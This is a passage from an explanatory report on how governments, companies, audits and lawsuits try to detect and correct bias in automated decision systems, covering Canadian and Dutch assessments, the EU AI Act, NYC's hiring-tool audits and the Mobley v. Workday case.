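One risk question concerns how well the system performs for people with different identities, but the directive sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. No score rules a system out, because even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. At the low end of the scale, one completed form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is 20 pages long and leads to no requirement for staff training, continuity planning or special approval.

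During a review of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, outside groups and officials asked the government for better assessments, stronger oversight and a public register of systems. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements work, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*.

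### The Dutch assessment of fundamental rights

Janneke Gerards and colleagues at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. Teams complete it through discussion, and it does not produce a score. They first discuss why they want the algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how staff will act on the output. For each right that the system might affect, they then consider how serious the interference is, whether the system will achieve its aim, and whether the organisation could achieve the same aim with less harm. If it could not, they consider whether the aim is important enough to justify the harm that remains.

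A scored form, for example, might add a few points for Rotterdam's language variables because they stand in for migrant background, and good answers elsewhere could offset those points. The Dutch questions would instead require the city to explain why it needed the variables at all, and whether random checks or a model without them would find enough of the errors. A team that could not answer would have a reason to stop. However, the method does not ensure that a team's reasoning is honest or well informed, and two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, as Amsterdam's official reviewers and its Participation Council did about Smart Check.

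### Internal audits and model cards

An impact assessment may rely on a developer's word that somebody has tested the model. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a procedure for checking this inside a company, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Auditors who did not build the system follow the project through five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

- *Scoping*: they compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and consider whom it could harm.
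- *Mapping*: they list the people involved and interview the staff who are building the system.
- *Artifact collection*: they gather the records that the developers should have kept, such as datasheets, and note what is missing.
- *Testing*: they try to make the system fail, and rank each possible failure by its likelihood and severity.
- *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan to fix, limit or abandon the system.

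Internal auditing borrows from industries such as aerospace, where engineers analyse possible failures before an aircraft flies. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that a company would not show outsiders. But they work for the company, so managers can overrule them or keep their findings secret.

One of the documents they collect is a *model card*, a short report on a finished model that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It states the model's intended and unsuitable uses, what data the developers used, and how well the model performs for each group and combination of groups. The paper's example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

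Developers often leave out this kind of information. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers completed the training section most often, but the evaluation and limitations sections were among those they most often left empty. A buyer would need those two sections most to find out whether a model works equally well for women and men.

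### Company offices and outside boards

Some companies have a permanent office that reviews risky projects. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI requires staff to report "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's access to work or credit, and then advises on whether and how to proceed. Such an office can also help remove a product that customers already use. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw face analysis features that were supposed to infer emotions, gender and age.

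The same announcement described a problem that Microsoft's tests before release had missed. In 2020, outside researchers ran recordings through speech recognition programs from several large companies, including Microsoft, and found that the programs made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft concluded that its tests had not covered enough varieties of speech, and brought in a sociolinguist to help.

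Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a board of outside experts to advise it. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, and paused them only after nine members publicly resigned, which immediately brought the company bad publicity.

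### The West Midlands police committee

A standing committee can follow a project from the first proposal to the results. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, and the region's elected police commissioner set one up in 2019. Its members include lawyers, academics and people with community work experience. They examine the force's data projects and publish their advice, but the chief constable makes the decision.

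At its early meetings, the committee examined a model meant to predict which known offenders would commit more serious crimes. Members asked how officers would use the predictions. They also worried about inputs such as police intelligence, which partly reflects whom officers already suspect.

The committee's clearest refusal concerned Most Serious Violence, a model the Home Office was funding to predict who would commit a first offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75 percent, then found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy for the West Midlands fell below 20 percent, WIRED reported in August 2020. The committee unanimously rejected a proposal to continue with the model in that form. Police had never used it in operations, and the developers did not develop that version further.

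This is one of the better documented cases of an ethics committee turning down a system before the police used it, but it is weaker evidence that such committees catch discrimination. The developers found the error themselves, and a model that was wrong four times out of five would have been hard to defend on any grounds. Because of the committee, the developers had to report the failure to people outside the force, in papers that journalists could read. A harder test would be a model that predicted well overall but wrongly flagged one group more often than others, because the police would then have a reason to want it.

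### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these checks compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing, credit and public benefits. It distinguishes *providers*, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from *deployers*, which use it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed and changed many of the Act's duties. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

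The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent them. Its rules address several of the problems that arise in data collection. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure; for the hospital algorithm, this would have meant stating that cost was used as a measure of need. They must pay special attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when police use crime forecasts to choose where to patrol. But the article specifies no fairness metric or maximum gap between groups, so a provider could formally comply with a test too small to detect any bias.

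Testing for bias by ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation requires data that European privacy law protects strictly. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias.

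Two of the conditions could make good testing harder. Other parties are not allowed to access the data, so an outside auditor would probably have to ask the company to run the tests, as the journalists in Amsterdam had to ask the city. And if Amsterdam had deleted its data after the correction seemed to work, it would have had to collect new data to discover that the gaps had reversed in the pilot.

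Deployers have a separate duty to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

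The duty to carry out this assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring system is exempt, although the system's provider must still follow the data rules.

Since the amendment, a deployer may refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of answering the same question twice. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could reduce the fundamental rights assessment to a privacy check. The concern is reasonable, because a system can handle personal data lawfully and still reject too many qualified women. Public bodies that want to do more can follow ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases.

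Most of these duties lie in the future:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | Already in force |
| Data rules and rights assessments for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Data rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Final date for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

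The original act would have applied the rules in the second row from August 2026. Private companies also have an exemption for older systems. If a hiring system is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, the high-risk rules don't apply to it, however long employers keep using it.

### Colorado replaces assessments with notices

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments. Businesses criticised these duties as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

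The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what limitations they know of, but it does not require anyone to carry out an impact assessment or test for bias. A developer that has never measured its system's error rates by race therefore has no known differences in those rates to report.

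Companies that use a system to help decide on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education or public benefits must tell people they use it. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

These rights help with individual mistakes, such as judging someone by another person's credit file. They are less useful against discrimination, because a rejected applicant can learn which kinds of data the employer used but not how often it rejected equally qualified applicants from other groups.

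Several systems that researchers have found to be biased would fall outside the law. It excludes advertising, so it would not apply to Meta's delivery of job ads. It also exempts hospitals and insurers covered by federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except when the decision concerns employment. A hospital that selected patients by predicted cost would therefore only have to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The exclusion for fraud prevention might also exempt a model like Rotterdam's.

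Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if it can be corrected and they did not violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The new law leaves Colorado's existing discrimination law in place, and complying with the new duties is no defence against a discrimination claim. When a system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide the fault between its developer and its user. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own part to the other, except that a developer can do so if the user applied the system in a way the developer never intended. Developers therefore have a financial reason to test for bias even though the new law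 doesn't require it.

### Whether human reviewers correct bias

Canada's higher impact levels, the European assessments and Colorado's right to reconsideration all rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Colorado requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the evidence and "does not default to the system output". Two experiments from 2025 suggest that this last condition is hard to meet.

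*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington, describes an experiment in which people followed a biased model's résumé recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Participants chose applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they selected white and non-white applicants about equally often. With biased recommendations, their choices shifted towards whichever group the model favoured, and they resisted only slightly even when the bias was severe. Participants who first took a psychological test of unconscious associations made choices that were 13 percent less biased.

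The participants were online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill, and experienced recruiters might do better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In later discussions, some of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Oversight can therefore also fail because a reviewer may notice a bias but see no reason to correct it.

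A reviewer who sees one case at a time is also unlikely to notice discrimination, because if a model marks women down slightly, each score may look reasonable. Reviewers would have a better chance if they made their own judgment before seeing the score, and if somebody regularly compared the final decisions by group. Mondaq reports that since Britain relaxed its limits on fully automated decisions in 2025, its data protection regulator has told employers to test recruitment systems regularly and review them for bias every month. Organisations could also run a test in which they add a few deliberately biased recommendations to the queue and count how many their reviewers catch.

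### Paperwork, and projects that stopped

Critics say that assessments produce documents without changing systems, and much of the evidence supports them. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people who develop or use high-risk systems don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. This finding draws on 38 interviews in five countries (Agence Europe, *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*), so it can describe the problem but can't show how common it is. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the agency also judged self-assessments to be often insufficient and thought they could encourage organisations to do the minimum.

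A more basic problem with voluntary checks is that nobody may know which systems exist. Without an inventory, an auditor cannot tell which assessments are missing. In April 2025 New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that state agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraudulent applications for driving licences. He found that the state had no inventory of these systems and gave agencies too little guidance and oversight to ensure that the systems were reliable and accurate. A 2023 audit by his office had found that New York City also lacked an effective framework for governing AI.

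Still, some projects did change or stop after a review. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras, the West Midlands developers dropped a version of their model, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam stopped using their welfare models. In every case but Axon's, officials had test results as well as a description of the risks. Amsterdam's written reviews had mostly favoured its model, so the city would probably have gone ahead if it had not seen the pilot's figures.

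These examples are unrepresentative because reporters are more likely to write about a cancelled police model than one that a committee quietly improved. Canada could easily provide better evidence by publishing the first version of each assessment next to the second. Researchers could then count how many departments changed a target, dropped an input or added a test between versions.

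## Bias audits and lawsuits after systems are in use

Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of many automated hiring tools, and employers must publish some of the results by sex and race. Most organisations keep such figures private. A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. In both cases, outsiders learn little unless someone has recorded which groups applicants belong to and is willing or obliged to share that information.

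### How New York City's audits work

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites, give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool, and let them request a different process. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

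The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

This is the threshold for the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Under its guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, but could still face a lawsuit under other laws.

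Like demographic parity, the impact ratio doesn't account for who was qualified. It also doesn't account for chance. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of 10 points or more would occur about 16 percent of the time even if the tool were equally likely to select either sex. With 10,000 of each, a ratio of 0.9 would almost certainly reflect a real difference, yet it satisfies the rule of thumb. The rule is also lenient when nearly everyone passes. If 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool has rejected women five times as often as men.

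Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In an example in the city's rules, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest for any race is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. Only 17 of the about 2,600 applicants are in that group. If the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so they could omit this one. The exemption keeps some meaningless figures out of the summaries, but it also lets an employer use a tool for years without publishing a ratio for the smallest groups of applicants.

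### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public list kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

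Many of the companies with no public audit may be within the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give a score and work experience equal weight doesn't need an audit, and employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" in an earlier study, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise.

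Of the 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of 386 ratios in 13 earlier reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being low, 56 percent of audits would have at least one low ratio. Neither the 53 percent nor the 96 percent measures the share of tools that discriminate.

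#### Pooled and invented data

Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth advances 50 men and 20 women. The pooled rates are 50 percent for men and 47 percent for women, a ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer can post this pooled result even though its own ratio is 0.4.

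Combining different jobs can also create a gap that no single job has:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Managers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.54 |

The combined ratio is low only because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. A reader would need the figures for each job to see this, but Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits. They also thought it likely that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue included results from the same analyses.

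When an employer has too few real records, the auditor may use *test data* instead, as about 16 percent of the reports did. In some audits, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats people. In others, the data produced identical selection rates for every group.

#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits left some people out for this reason. Some audits left out far more people than they included. The law requires auditors to report the number left out, but not how many of those people the tool selected.

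The omission can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and also rejects 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 42 of 140 women, or 30 percent, and the true ratio is 0.60. If all 40 were men, the men's rate falls to 36 percent and women become the most selected group. If the 40 were evenly split, the ratio stays at 0.84. The ratio falls below 0.8 if at least 23 of the 40 were women.

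Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. Because the audits don't say whom the tools selected among the *x* people left out, the researchers allowed for both extremes. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The researchers added all the missing people to one group at a time and kept the other groups' rates fixed. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, which reduced the share to 28 percent. The second figure is more realistic, although it still allows for the tool having rejected everyone who was left out. Neither figure estimates how many ratios were actually below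 0.8.

#### The middle of the list and the top

For tools that give scores, auditors have to count how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample, but employers seldom interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report gaps across the whole range of scores, because employers use different thresholds.

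Some companies drew stronger conclusions from their audits than the data allowed. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no biases influenced its screening, but its public summary didn't give the number of applicants in each group or the number left out. One auditor rated tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

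### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had neither followed its own written procedure nor consulted the city's technology office.

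The department mostly waited for complaints. A vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that it received two in two years, and that 9 of the 12 test calls auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Twelve calls is a small sample, but the result makes the small number of complaints poor evidence that employers obeyed the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never tells them that it used one.

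The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train its staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though DCI has an interest in predicting this because it sells the audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and more honest summaries, but the rules still allow pooled data, median scores and the omission of people whose race or sex is unknown.

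### What a disparate-impact case must show

A plaintiff suing over a hiring tool has to prove more than a low impact ratio. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists three elements of a disparate-impact claim: a significant disparate impact on a protected group, a specific practice or criterion that the plaintiff identifies, and proof that this practice or criterion caused the disparity.

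Causation is usually the hardest of the three to prove with hiring software, because people and programs both take part in the decision. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from people over 40 and 1,000 from younger people. Using a screening tool, it interviews 50 of the older applicants and 100 of the younger ones, a ratio of 0.5. If it had interviewed 95 older and 100 younger applicants from similar groups before it adopted the tool, the tool is the likely cause. If it had interviewed 50 and 100 then too, the recruiters or the job requirements may be responsible. An audit that reports only the ratio of 0.5 cannot distinguish these cases.

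As in *Griggs*, the employer can still win by showing that the practice is a business necessity under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race and sex. The law firm Parsons Behle gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. This rule may exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if the work requires it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and all of them turned him down. HR Dive reports that many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, which led him to infer that they were automated. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that software could have treated this as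 a sign of his race.

Mobley's rejections are grounds for suspicion, but to establish a disparate impact the plaintiffs need to compare outcomes across groups. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony in a Reuters story relayed by Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for every offer, so many people will have long runs of rejections whether or not the tools discriminate.

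#### Who is responsible

Workday sells software and does not employ the people its customers hire. Judge Rita Lin decided that it was not an "employment agency", since nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers had delegated to Workday the job of advancing and rejecting applicants. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case rests on disparate impact.

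One tool in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to compare the skills in a job posting with those in an application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anybody, because its software cannot reject people without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin replied that Mobley's theory covers any participation in the decision, not just automatic rejection. The theory is also broader than New York's definition. A recruiter who treats the "low" label as one of several equal factors might not need a bias audit, but the label could still contribute to a disparate impact.

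#### The collective of older applicants

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a preliminary *collective*, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday objected that employers used its features differently and that applicants had different qualifications. The judge held that the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40, was the same for everyone. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. According to Law and the Workplace (2025), it told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The judge answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

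The order's only effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. The court did not find that Workday's software discriminates. At that stage, the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that they were in a similar position. More than 15,000 people joined the case.

#### The fight over data

The plaintiffs then requested the data that would show whether the tools had treated groups differently. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied most of the request on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

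Workday had run its own bias tests, but the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for business purposes, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain them on demand. Some employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs won access to the workforce reports that Workday had submitted to the government. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so these reports might indicate whether it knew of possible disparities.

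The following month Workday told HR Dive that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The results might show no such harm, but the public and the plaintiffs cannot check them. Judge Beeler held that a company does not give up privilege merely by mentioning outside court that it runs such tests. Workday had also told Fortune (2025) that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. But as the postcode example showed, a tool can discriminate against a group even if it neither receives nor identifies people's group membership.

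#### The rulings and filings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let applicants who live outside California pursue claims under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer to argue that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a claim that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them, so the dismissals do not settle whether those claims had merit.

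In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify the rest of the case as a class action. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In the first, it opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that it said would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers. It argued that two companies had built the three features in dispute, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and whom to reject. In the second, it asked her to break up the age collective, so that each person would have to sue separately.

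Workday's best argument is that its software may never have scored many of these applicants. The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to about 600 employers, and Workday says only 112 of those had switched on one of the features. Applicants do not belong in the collective if no challenged feature scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, even if an employer treated them unfairly. Lawyers could answer this objection with records of which employers used which features and when.

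Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and from those that did not. This is much weaker evidence, because most applications fail whether or not the employer uses a biased tool. A useful test would compare the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers.

Nobody appears to have made that comparison for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must prove both a disparity and its cause, but it is not evidence that the tools treat older people fairly. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

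### The dispute over disparate impact

The federal government now opposes much of the legal theory behind *Mobley*. President Trump argued in an April 2025 executive order that the theory pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid being sued. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

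The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further on 9 June 2026, issuing an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate both Title VII and the Constitution. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion. The guidelines include the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to Manatt's *DOJ*, the office reasoned that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but has never guaranteed equal outcomes. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). An employer would be liable only if the unequal effects gave strong reason to infer intent to discriminate.

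The worry about balancing has some basis. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 could raise it by finding a better test, but lowering the pass mark for one group would be quicker, and would mean treating applicants differently because of their race or sex. Title VII already forbids this, and an employer may keep a test with a ratio of 0.7 if it can show that the job requires the test. As the research on model multiplicity found, employers can sometimes also find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, without using group membership in any decision.

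Requiring intent would make discrimination law much weaker against software, because tools like Amazon's and the hospital algorithm can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. People who think the law should punish only bad motives may accept that result, but it will not satisfy those who think the law should also remove unjustified barriers, as the Supreme Court did in *Griggs*.

According to the National Law Review, the opinion would also require plaintiffs to prove both that a practice caused the disparity and that the practice was unreasonable. The court in *Mobley* already requires proof of causation. Requiring proof of unreasonableness would be a larger change, since Title VII now makes the employer justify the practice. Applicants would have to show what is wrong with a model's criteria even if they cannot examine the model.

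Lawyers disagree about how much the DOJ opinion matters. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that Title VII has not changed and people can still bring private lawsuits. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) expects little effect on most employers. In 2025, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted that federal agencies would bring few or no such cases and that states and private plaintiffs would bring more.

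The opinion may still discourage employers from looking for bias. Bloomberg Government reports that it complicates the decision whether to keep testing for unintentional discrimination. An employer that finds a racial gap and changes its tool might fear being accused of taking race into account. But an employer that stops testing remains exposed to private and state lawsuits, and will know less about its own hiring if it has to defend itself.

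If a court adopted the opinion's reasoning, the race and sex claims against Workday under Title VII would be at risk, because Judge Lin has already rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally. The age, disability and California claims rest on other statutes, so they would not automatically fail too.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition covers AI that has the effect of discriminating, so a worker does not have to prove intent. The act also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. This ban would rule out a hiring model like the postcode model in the earlier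 loan example, but it does not cover other proxies.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's law SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there could not use a vendor's software as an excuse. An applicant would still have to show that discrimination took place, which requires the same data that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get. By comparison, Colorado's new law relies mainly on notices and explanations, and the EU's law relies mainly on duties that apply before a system is in use.

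### What audits and lawsuits can each reveal

Audits and court disclosure give access to different information, as a comparison of New York's law with the record in *Mobley* shows:

| | Local Law 144 audit | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by race and sex | Public, but may combine several employers | Plaintiffs have to seek applicant records from individual employers |
| Effects by age and disability | Not required | Part of the claims, but the data obtained lacks age |
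| How the tool works and who used it | Largely absent | Partly described in orders and filings |
| The vendor's internal bias tests | Not required | Privileged |
| What happens if there is a large gap | The employer publishes it | The employer or vendor may have to justify it |

An audit costs applicants nothing and is published every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It could give a plaintiff the first element of a disparate-impact claim, and the city's law leaves people free to sue. Employers know this, so they have a reason to decide that their tools fall outside the law's definition. Unlike name-swapping tests, audits and lawsuits based on selection rates can't hold qualifications constant, although lawyers who obtain full applications can compare people with similar records.

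A lawsuit can examine matters that an audit does not cover, such as who switched on which feature, but it is slow. Mobley's case will be more than four years old when the judge hears the motions in March 2027, and the judge has not yet decided whether the software treated anybody unfairly. Plaintiffs in other lawsuits seek access to the data itself. In January 2026, job applicants sued another hiring platform, Eightfold AI, under a law that requires companies to disclose credit data and correct mistakes in it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*.

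Lawsuits can also make companies more secretive about bias. After the ruling on Workday's tests, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. This helps a company get honest advice about a flawed product, but it keeps the best evidence from people the product may have harmed. Companies would probably find it harder to withhold tests that they must by law give to a regulator, since the judge counted it in Workday's favour that the company had not submitted its tests to one.

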